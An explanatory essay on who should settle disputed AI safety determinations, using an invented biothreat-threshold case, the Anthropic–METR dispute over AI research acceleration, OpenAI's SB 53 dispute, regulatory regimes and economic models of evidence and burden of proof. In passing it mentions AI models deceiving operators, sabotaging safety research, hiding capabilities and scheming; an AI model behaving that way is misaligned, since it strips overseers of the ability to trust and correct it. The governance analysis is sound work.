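# Who should decide disputed questions of AI safety: judges, panels, reviewers, certifiers and appeals

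## What is a contested AI safety determination, and who settles one today?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They check, for example, whether a model could break into computer networks, take over much of the work of AI research, or help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then compares the results with limits that it has usually written itself and published in a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A model that crosses a limit should get stronger safeguards, and the company may have to hold it back until they are ready.

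Outside organisations and government agencies test some of the same models, and they do not always get the same results. Employees sometimes think their own company's tests were poor. People who accept the same results can still interpret the limit differently. Someone has to settle these disagreements because the model must be either released or held back.

A *determination* is a ruling on a disputed safety question, such as whether a model crosses a danger threshold. The *adjudicator* is the person or body whose ruling settles the dispute, whether or not anyone can appeal it. The *developer* is the company that builds the model, and an *evaluator* is a person or organisation outside the developer's management that tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. An evaluator's finding is usually closer to testimony than to a ruling, because the evaluator gives an opinion and the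 developer decides what to do about it. Ordinary usage blurs these roles, as when a newspaper reports that an evaluator "found" a model dangerous, which sounds like a ruling.

### What people disagree about

People who argue over whether a model is safe may disagree about facts, a threshold or values, and they often don't notice which.

Questions of fact concern what a model can do and what happened in an incident. Tests provide direct but imperfect evidence about them. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, and a developer that wants a low score can get one without dishonesty by putting little effort into the test.

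A threshold is a rule, and people can agree on every fact and still dispute whether the facts meet it, much as they might dispute a contract. Settling such a dispute requires knowing the rule's text, what its writers wanted it to do, and how they last applied it, and laboratory skill is not much help.

How much risk is acceptable, and for whose benefit, is a question of values. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly attack by one in ten thousand and speed up the search for new antibiotics. More testing would not settle whether to release it. A biologist has no more standing to decide than anyone else, and the developer arguably has less, since it collects the revenue while other people face most of the danger.

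In practice the three are hard to separate. Frameworks are full of words like "substantial" and "significant", and anyone who interprets them makes a value judgement while appearing only to read the text. Value judgements can also affect how people view the evidence, since a manager who thinks a limit is too strict has a reason to doubt the test that puts the model over it. This matters when choosing an adjudicator, because the person best able to measure a model's skill at virology may be someone nobody would choose to decide how much risk a city should bear.

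### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to release a model, Larkfield 3, in three weeks. Under its own published framework, Larkfield must add strong safeguards before it releases any model that gives "substantial help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and those safeguards won't be ready for six months. Larkfield measures help with a trial. Volunteers without laboratory training plan a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure, half with the model and half with only a search engine. If the model group scores at least twice as high as the other group, the model is over the threshold.

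Larkfield's trial gives a ratio of 1.6. Osier, a nonprofit evaluator, runs its own trial and gets 2.4. Then Ines Dahl, an employee who worked on Larkfield's trial, tells her managers it was too weak. The volunteers had two hours with a version of the model that still refused many of their questions, while a determined attacker would have weeks and look for ways around the refusals.

The factual question is how much the model helps. There is also a threshold question, because Larkfield set the ratio at two but never specified how long the volunteers should have or which version of the model they should use. So both trials could be honest and competent. Someone might also accept Osier's figure and still say that a doubling is the wrong threshold, or that a small reduction in a small risk doesn't justify six months without the model.

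Everyone in the case has a stake in the answer. If it is "below", Larkfield gets six more months of sales and keeps pace with its rivals. It would suffer badly if an attack followed, but that loss is unlikely and distant, and the victims would bear most of it. Osier has reason to be mild because it needs developers to let it in next time, but it also needs donors and a reputation for catching what others miss, which give it reason to be alarmed. Dahl risks her job, and she owns Larkfield shares that would lose value in a delay. But if she lost an earlier argument about how to design the trial, Osier's number vindicates her. Officials may want the model for their own agencies, and they will take some of the blame if something goes wrong. A delay would hurt medical researchers waiting for Larkfield 3, and a careless release would endanger everyone within reach of a weapon.

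An adjudicator can err through a *wrongful block*, which stops or restricts a deployment that was safe enough, or a *wrongful clearance*, which allows one that was not. Which error is more likely depends a good deal on rules set before anyone looks at the evidence. The *burden of proof* is the duty to prove a claim, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how probable a claim must be before the adjudicator acts on it. Suppose the adjudicator reads both trials and estimates a 40% chance that Larkfield 3 is over the threshold. On that same evidence, the release goes ahead if Osier must show that the model is more likely than not over the threshold, but waits if Larkfield must show with 90% confidence that it is under.

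The *default* is what happens to the deployment while the dispute is undecided. If a ruling takes two months and Larkfield may release the model in the meantime, the public could already have had it for five weeks by the time Osier wins. In an appeal, the *standard of review* is how wrong the first ruling must look before a reviewer may change it.

Larkfield might also bring in a *certification body*, which checks a product or company against set requirements and attests that it meets them. Some proposals would have governments license private evaluators, called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), to assess AI developers. Any of these people and bodies can suffer *capture*, the bending of an adjudicator's judgement towards the interests of a party or a political patron. *Retaliation* means punishing someone for reporting, testing, dissenting or ruling. Dahl has the most to fear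 from it, though Osier could lose its access. *Legitimacy* is the belief, including among those who lose, that an adjudicator is entitled to decide and should be obeyed. Today Larkfield's own chief executive would probably make the ruling, and Osier and Dahl might understandably not accept it.

### Anthropic, METR and a factor of two

A case similar to Larkfield, but involving AI research instead of biology, happened at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. A company with such AI could move faster than its own safety staff can follow, let alone anyone outside.

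Zinner (2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models to improve as much in one year as they would have in two years at the baseline rate. The baseline is partly the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has recorded without much help from AI, and partly a guess at how fast the company would be moving now without that help. The second way also requires that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend looks likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues.

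The argument over whether Anthropic was near this line began before the summer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and in May METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the cited results were little evidence either way, because of the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and earlier METR research showing that answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also records that Anthropic relied on internal test suites and monitoring that the public could not see.

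Anthropic had revised the threshold by the time of its next report, in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the change in its own section, beside one on a revised threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The revision may well have been an improvement, but it means that the company under examination changed the threshold between examinations.

In the public version of its August report, which covered the situation as of 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which did not quite match. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also called it plausible that the true overall figure was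 above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was true of that figure, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed" for July. The two sides were therefore fairly close on whether the models had crossed the threshold, but further apart on what Anthropic should have told the public about it.

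On the same day, METR published a second, larger study that addressed the question as of October. Anthropic had given METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October, though METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and changing one assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

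The threshold is two. With figures like these, neither side could easily have proved its case in October, whether Anthropic was trying to show that it was below the threshold or METR that it was above, so whichever side carried the burden of proof would lose. The baseline was also open to dispute. Anthropic's progress was rather slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was, and the policy uses the company's fastest earlier progress as the baseline. Some informed readers still reached a firm view. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went through the threshold's conditions in turn and argued that Anthropic had already met them. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version, so she had to rely on her colleagues' word for the causal half of her argument, that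 AI was the main reason for the faster pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. These terms were better than those of a lighter review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review.

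Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and also described the material as commercially sensitive. The safety reason is serious, since the threshold is partly meant to guard against faster rivals. But a company would want the same redactions for commercial reasons, and a reader cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision. Someone with the authority to see everything and rule on what had to stay secret could have told them apart, but nobody had that authority. The difficulty also arises outside METR's work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleased by how much the company had revealed in August, presuming that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

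On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic ruled that it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and stated this in an amendment to its draft prospectus, where it had warned on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the ruling on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the technical document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model itself did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading.

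There is a good case for ruling on expectation, because the research behind a trend is already done by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores, and a company that waits for proof will always be late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, and its forecasts were among the things METR could not publish.

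Meeting the threshold did not by itself halt anything. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work, monitor insiders ("humans as well as AI systems themselves") for signs of trouble, do more security and alignment research, and report its progress to outside reviewers. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. So the developer wrote the rule, revised it, held the evidence, decided what others could see of it, made the determination and chose the consequences. METR's influence came entirely from the access Anthropic granted and from what METR was able to publish. The extent of that influence is hard to judge because the warning of 2 November came before METR's reports.

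### OpenAI and the meaning of its own framework

The Anthropic dispute took place outside any court or agency. A February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex involved a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which had come into force in January. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about whether they are doing so. The state can therefore enforce promises that a company made voluntarily.

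Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework contains safeguards for such models, meant to stop an AI from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. According to OpenAI, the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which this model lacked.

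OpenAI also conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It had set out its reading in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small policy group that had worked on SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Calvin was not neutral, since a few months earlier he had accused OpenAI of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics (Fortune, 2025).

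OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about the facts as well as the wording. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no definitive test for that. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one lacked long-range autonomy. The Project's claim is about who has the burden of proof, which matters because both OpenAI's substitute tests and a different model's benchmark record look like thin evidence of whether the safeguards were necessary.

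The Midas Project's other argument was stronger. It said that a company which finds its own rule unclear should clarify it before releasing a model. When OpenAI explained its rule alongside the model's release, it was the rule's author, its interpreter and an interested party at once. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but it isn't obvious that they would treat a safety framework the same way. A strict rule of that kind would also push developers to promise as little as possible. Tyler Johnston, the Project's founder, thought SB 53 already required very little, since a company chooses its own plan and then only has to follow it and be honest about it.

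The California Attorney General could have taken these questions to court. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors have ordinary reasons for not commenting, but their silence means outsiders can't tell whether an investigation is under way or closed. Until someone brings a case, OpenAI acts on its own interpretation.

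### Who has the last word now

In most disputes the developer has the final say. Its staff find the facts, evaluators add findings from what the developer lets them see, and an executive decides, perhaps after hearing from an internal committee such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Nobody else needs to agree before a release. Larkfield could read Osier's report, hear Dahl's concern and still ship the model on schedule.

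Laws in California, New York and Illinois slightly limit this power. The three states base their oversight of frontier AI on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety framework, publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and share its assessments of catastrophic risk. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez,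 *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Under SB 53, the developer is still the first to determine the facts. The state sees what the developer discloses and what employees report, since the law protects some employees who report dangers. If the Attorney General thinks a company has broken its framework or misled the public about it, the office can sue, and a judge decides. The statute's remedy is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. California does not approve models in advance, so the judge would normally be considering a model already in use.

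In the Larkfield case, the Attorney General could argue that a two-hour trial with a half-refusing model was not an honest application of Larkfield's own test. That is a threshold question, which courts handle well. The state could not argue that Larkfield should have drawn its line at a ratio of 1.5, because SB 53 lets the company choose the line. A developer that scrupulously follows a lax framework is therefore in a safer legal position than one that promised more and fell slightly short.

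New York's RAISE Act also lets the state's Attorney General seek fines in court, and it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. A developer that has met its duties to publish, follow a framework and report incidents does not need a license or an official's permission to release a model.

At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, EO 14409, on 2 June 2026. It directs national security officials to build a classified set of tests for cyber capability, and a model that scores above a classified level becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to a first circle of "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary, as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes. Officials therefore make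 their own findings, which the states mostly don't, but the order gives them no way to hold back a model if its developer declines to take part. The order wouldn't help with Larkfield 3 anyway, because the tests cover cyberattacks, not biology.

The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. Liu would have federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess the models, while cleared agencies kept the final decision. These centres take no money from developers, already hold security clearances, and have worked with the agencies before. Liu grants that another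 assessor would add time and expense. A harder problem is that the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less well placed to tell the NSA it was wrong than to resist a developer.

Bills before Congress would give federal officials firmer powers. The European Union has already given such powers to the European Commission, its executive arm. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, which include those behind chatbots, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules through its AI Office. The developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" must first evaluate it and reduce the dangers. The Commission can then demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of outside specialists can also send the Commission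 a formal alert about a model that worries them.

The Commission can then require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision before the EU's courts. Osier and Dahl could take their evidence to the Commission, and an official who found it convincing could order new tests and act on the results. But Larkfield would not need the Commission's permission to launch, so it could release Larkfield 3 in three weeks as planned, and the investigation would begin with the model already in use.

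## How should a decision-maker weigh evidence from parties with a stake in the outcome?

Most of the evidence about Larkfield 3 will come from people who want a particular answer, whether Larkfield's chief executive, a judge or an official in Brussels rules on it. The decision-maker can't ignore these people, because they also know the most. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly with courts, regulators and lobbyists in mind.

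### Reading a party's silence

Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that when a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, a sophisticated and well-informed adjudicator may not need an opposing party to bring out the truth.

To see why, suppose Larkfield has run its trial, everyone knows this, and the adjudicator will see either the true ratio or nothing. If the ratio was 1.1, the best result anyone thought possible, Larkfield will show it, so an adjudicator who sees nothing can conclude that the ratio was above 1.1. Larkfield would then also want to show a ratio of 1.3, because otherwise the adjudicator would lump it in with 1.8 and 2.5. The adjudicator can therefore infer from silence that the ratio was above 1.3, and the same reasoning continues up the scale until only a developer with the worst possible result gains nothing by disclosing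 it. Developers thus have little reason to withhold results from an adjudicator who always infers the worst from silence.

The argument needs all of these conditions:

- The party cannot fake the evidence, or present evidence about one thing as evidence about another.
- The adjudicator knows that the party has the evidence.
- Showing it costs the party little, so the only reason to hold it back is that it is damaging.
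- The adjudicator knows which answer the party wants and which facts matter.
- The adjudicator actually draws the harsh conclusion and acts on it.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. In laboratory versions of this game, people tend to judge silence too generously, even when they can consult each other or when the game involves something as familiar as hygiene ratings. Having opposing parties can help. One of the Milgrom and Roberts results, as restated by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, is that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Larkfield would want people to know if its model was safe, and Osier would want them to know if it was dangerous, but this only works if Osier has the evidence.

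Often only the developer can run the best tests, so the adjudicator doesn't know what evidence exists. Larkfield may have run six trials and shown only the mildest result, or it may have avoided a trial whose result it feared, leaving no result to disclose. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a party that investigates in secret and can misreport only within limits. The adjudicator in the model is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the party discovered. That is reassuring about hidden results, but it doesn't help with questions the party chose not to investigate. An adjudicator could deal with those by listing the required tests before anyone has results, then treating a missing test as harshly as a missing result.

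The ban on forgery also doesn't rule out misleading results. Larkfield's 1.6 was a true measurement, but of a model that refused many of the volunteers' questions. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not use public documents and ordinary access to verify that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving. A company could therefore present a genuine result for the wrong model, perhaps without meaning to.

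Secrecy causes a different problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has an honest reason for staying silent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that publishing details of safeguards and stress tests could expose weaknesses to attackers, but that developers may also hesitate to publish them because they show that the safeguards are poor.

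Suppose an adjudicator starts out thinking that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that developers of dangerous models always withhold the evidence, and developers of safe ones withhold it half the time for security reasons. Out of 100 such cases, evidence would be withheld for 20 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so the probability of danger when evidence is withheld is only one in three. If only one in ten developers of safe models withheld evidence for security reasons, the probability would be 20 in 28, or 71%. A developer with bad news therefore benefits when security is a common and accepted excuse. Readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic were in roughly the adjudicator's position, since they couldn't tell how often a company with nothing to hide would have made the same redactions.

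The best remedy is to let the adjudicator see evidence that the public can't. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. The most open is full publication. At the most restricted, researchers register that a restriction exists and why, then release the material once the risk has fallen. Between these, they can share sensitive material with vetted outsiders who try to reproduce the result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that a developer say when it is withholding evidence, explain what part that evidence plays in its argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Once Larkfield can show its evidence privately to someone with the right clearance, security becomes a weak excuse for refusing. If it still refuses, the adjudicator can go back to inferring the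 worst.

The public would still have to rely on a summary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer, describes a summary that covers the review's scope and the evaluators' access, main findings and doubts, but omits the underlying evidence. Publishing only the fact that a review took place would be worse, because readers might take the developer's participation as proof that its practices were adequate.

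### Partisan investigators and neutral ones

Someone also has to find the evidence, which takes money and effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may find more evidence than one neutral investigator would.

In a simple version of their model, there may be one piece of evidence for releasing an AI system and another against. Searching for each piece costs the investigator K and succeeds with probability *x*. If only one piece turns up, the adjudicator follows it. If both or neither turn up, the adjudicator keeps the status quo. The investigator's reward depends on the ruling because it is hard to specify in advance what good evidence will look like.

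Suppose a neutral investigator receives a bonus *w* for any ruling that changes the status quo, and each search costs K and succeeds with probability *x*. Searching one side earns *xw* on average. Searching both earns 2*x*(1 − *x*)*w*, because the investigator gets the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds. When *x* is 0.6, the second search lowers the chance of a bonus from 60% to 48% and costs another K. The investigator therefore never does the second search, since it could cancel out the first discovery and make it look as if they had done nothing. When *x* is below one half, a large enough bonus will get both searches done, but at 0.4 that bonus pays an average of 6K for work that costs 2K.

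If a decision-maker hires two advocates and pays each only if their own side wins, each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which is 24% when *x* is 0.6. A bonus of about 4.2K is just enough to make each search worthwhile, and the average total payment is 2K, exactly the cost of the two searches. The bonus needn't be money. A government testing institute that found one strong reason to block a model and one strong reason to release it would write a balanced report that changed nothing, and legislators might not remember the report when they set the institute's budget.

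In Shin's model in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, an arbitrator does better by hearing the two parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are.

Advocates have drawbacks too. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, notes that they suppress useful findings, duplicate each other's work and may distort or invent evidence. They also do badly when two pieces of evidence matter only in combination. For example, an adjudicator might want to let vetted hospitals use Larkfield 3, but only with proof both that the model is too dangerous for general release and that Larkfield can keep it inside the hospitals. Larkfield doesn't want to prove that its model is dangerous, and Osier has little reason to prove that Larkfield can contain it. A neutral investigator could pursue both.

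Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding a party can reduce what the adjudicator learns when disclosure is costly, because each party may disclose less if it expects the other to disclose more.

The larger difficulty in AI is that the two sides have such unequal resources. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adjudicator who works from each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral inquirer who takes the average of a sample. Neither method is always better, because the parties have better information but the inquirer has no reason to select favourable results. But suppose Larkfield can run forty trials and Osier only two. Larkfield's most favourable result will probably be much further from the truth than Osier's, so the midpoint between them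 will favour Larkfield.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used data from a laboratory experiment that compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. In the adversarial version, two disputants controlled which facts came out, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and the disputants were only witnesses. The inquisitorial referees uncovered more and ruled more accurately when only the disputant who deserved to lose knew about a damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other disputant had a clue about that fact.

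An outside evaluator usually has no such clue about a developer's private results, which favours an inquiry. But if Dahl can tell Osier how Larkfield ran its trial, Osier will know exactly what to ask. Even then, a laboratory referee only has to uncover a fact that somebody in the room already knows, while perhaps nobody at Larkfield knows how much its model would help a determined attacker.

Block and Parker found that adversarial referees were more inclined to split the stake equally when the decisive fact never came out. An equal split would be dangerous here because the midpoint between Larkfield's 1.6 and Osier's 2.4 is 2.0, exactly at the threshold, and either side could have moved it by reporting a more extreme number.

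There is a good case for giving the adjudicator its own laboratory. The neutral investigator in *Advocates* does poorly because its reward depends on the ruling. If the adjudicator could pay for each piece of evidence, whichever way it pointed, one neutral investigator would search just as hard as two advocates. AI testing often comes close to meeting this condition, because a contract can specify the number of volunteers, their hours and the version of the model. The laboratory would need the power to demand the version specified, including one that doesn't refuse requests, and a budget that didn't depend on its findings.

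Larkfield and Osier would still be useful as critics. Each could propose tests and attack the other's, and the laboratory could run the best of them under conditions fixed before anyone saw a result. Stephenson gives the example of an agency and a legislature that would both ban a chemical if it caused cancer and allow it if it didn't, but disagree about what to do while the evidence is inconclusive. Better evidence settles a dispute like that, but not one between people who disagree about how much cancer is acceptable.

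### How likely must the danger be?

After all this, the adjudicator will still be uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, B the cost of a wrongful block, and L the cost of a wrongful clearance. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*)B. Clearing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost of clearing is *p*L. The adjudicator should block when

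*p*L > (1 − *p*)B,

which rearranges to

*p* > B/(B + L).

For Larkfield 3, take "dangerous" to mean over the threshold, and suppose that a wrongful six-month block would cost $200 million. That figure should include delayed medical research and the value customers would have got from the model, but not all of Larkfield's lost profits, since some would go to rivals. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous Larkfield 3 without the safeguards would add a 1% chance of an attack costing $1 trillion. Then L is $10 billion, and the adjudicator should block if *p* is above 200/10,200, or about 2%.

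The adjudicator in the invented case put *p* at 40%, which makes the expected cost $4 billion for clearing the model and $120 million for blocking it. Requiring Osier to show that danger is more likely than not would be right only if the two errors cost the same. Requiring Larkfield to show with 90% confidence that its model is under the threshold means blocking the model at any *p* above 10%, which is right if a wrongful clearance costs nine times as much as a wrongful block.

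A temporary hold requires even less evidence. If stopping the launch for a month to run a better trial would cost $50 million, the threshold is 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. But this assumes that the trial would reveal any danger and that the adjudicator would then block the model. A hold that just postponed the same release would prevent much less harm. If the trial had a 50% chance of detecting the danger, the hold would avert half of L on average, and the threshold would rise to about 1%.

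Reversibility matters for the same reason. Larkfield can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. If being able to withdraw Larkfield 3 reduced L to $1 billion, the threshold for the six-month block would be 17%.

### Burden, standard and default

The formula sets the standard of proof but not who should have the burden of meeting it. If the evidence is fixed, the choice makes no difference. Larkfield 3 stays off the market whether Osier must show at least a 2% chance of danger or Larkfield must show more than a 98% chance of safety. But the burden affects what evidence people produce. Stephenson argues that people do more research when they dislike what will happen if they do none. If Larkfield loses when the evidence is inconclusive, it has a reason to pay for a longer trial with a model that doesn't refuse. If Osier loses in that case, Larkfield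 has a reason to keep its trial short, and Osier can't run a good one without Larkfield's help. Shin also favours putting the burden on the better-informed party.

Leaving the burden with Larkfield has another advantage if the adjudicator has its own laboratory. A developer that expects the state to do the testing may do less of its own, but it has less reason to cut back if scant evidence counts against it.

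The default may matter more than either, since Larkfield could launch well before any ruling. A short hold does less harm than a six-month block, so the adjudicator can reasonably impose one on weaker evidence. That harm grows with time, so the hold should have an end date, after which the adjudicator needs to find a probability above the higher threshold of 2% to keep the model off the market. The time limit should start running only when Larkfield has handed over what the adjudicator asked for, because otherwise Larkfield could win by stalling.

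These rules will also change what developers do before any dispute begins. Larkfield might start work on its safeguards a year earlier, or it might abandon a useful model that would have been safe. The formula leaves out both effects, and the adjudicator can't see the abandoned models.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

The parties will dispute *p* as fiercely as they disputed the trial results, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of danger from a 3% chance. Their disagreement sometimes matters less when the threshold is low, since someone who puts *p* at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% would both block. But a low threshold also means that a developer will rarely be able to prove its model safe enough. An adjudicator who demanded 98% confidence from measurements as imprecise as METR's at Anthropic might clear almost no models.

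L is even more of a guess. If it is $1 billion, the threshold for the six-month block is 17%, and if it is $100 billion, the threshold is 0.2%. Someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss gets a threshold of zero and can never release anything. An adjudicator can instead calculate how large L must be to justify blocking. With *p* at 40% and B at $200 million, the answer is $300 million, and people who disagree wildly about L may still agree that it is higher than that. In closer cases the choice of L decides the outcome. That choice is largely a value judgement, so a legislature or another public body should set at least a range for L. It should do so before the dispute begins, because an adjudicator who chose L after seeing the evidence could justify almost any ruling.

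A low threshold also encourages people to exaggerate danger. If a 0.5% chance of danger is enough to delay a launch, a rival or a determined critic can impose a $50 million cost by raising only a little doubt. Stephenson describes what happens when a scientist who favours regulation reports to a more conservative policymaker who can't check the evidence. The scientist has a reason to exaggerate the hazard, and the policymaker knows this and discounts the report, so an honest report of a moderate hazard may have no effect. After too many false alarms, adjudicators could also start to ignore accurate warnings.

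The adjudicator can limit this by requiring a challenger to produce checkable evidence, such as a test that others can repeat, before a hold begins and the burden passes to the developer. Dahl's account of the two-hour trial would qualify, because the adjudicator could compare it with Larkfield's records, but a bare assertion that the model is terrifying would not. Reports that go against a party's known leanings also deserve extra weight, so Osier's warning about Larkfield 3 should count for more if Osier has tested other models and said they were safe.

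## When is a single decision-maker the right choice?

One person can rule on Larkfield 3 as soon as they have read both trials and questioned Dahl. A panel of five has to find a day when everyone is free, then circulate drafts and bargain over the wording. The launch is three weeks away, so a panel might not rule before then.

A single adjudicator can also give consistent reasons for a ruling. Suppose a panel of three agrees to block Larkfield 3 only if Osier's trial was sound and Larkfield's existing safeguards are too weak. The first member accepts both points, the second accepts only that the trial was sound, and the third accepts only that the safeguards are too weak. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three members vote to clear the model. Larkfield would struggle to learn from that ruling what to do next time. A single adjudicator may reason badly, but the ruling will follow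 from reasons that one person holds.

### Who answers for the decision?

The other argument for a single adjudicator is that nobody can hide behind a committee. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want AI companies, among others, to say publicly who can stop a dangerous system. They would accept an answer only if it contained four things:

- a named person with defined authority, whom others can question afterwards
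- the date when the arrangement took effect
- a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them
- a power to stop the system that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or else an admission that neither has happened.

If Larkfield replied that its safety committee carefully reviews every launch, it would fail on all four. The paper also proposes that the company record each decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and what the owner replied. If the owner overrode a warning, the public would learn the owner's name, but only an independent supervisor would know the challenger's, which would help someone like Dahl.

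Demanding a tested power is sensible, because people often hesitate to use a drastic power for the first time. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its milder powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

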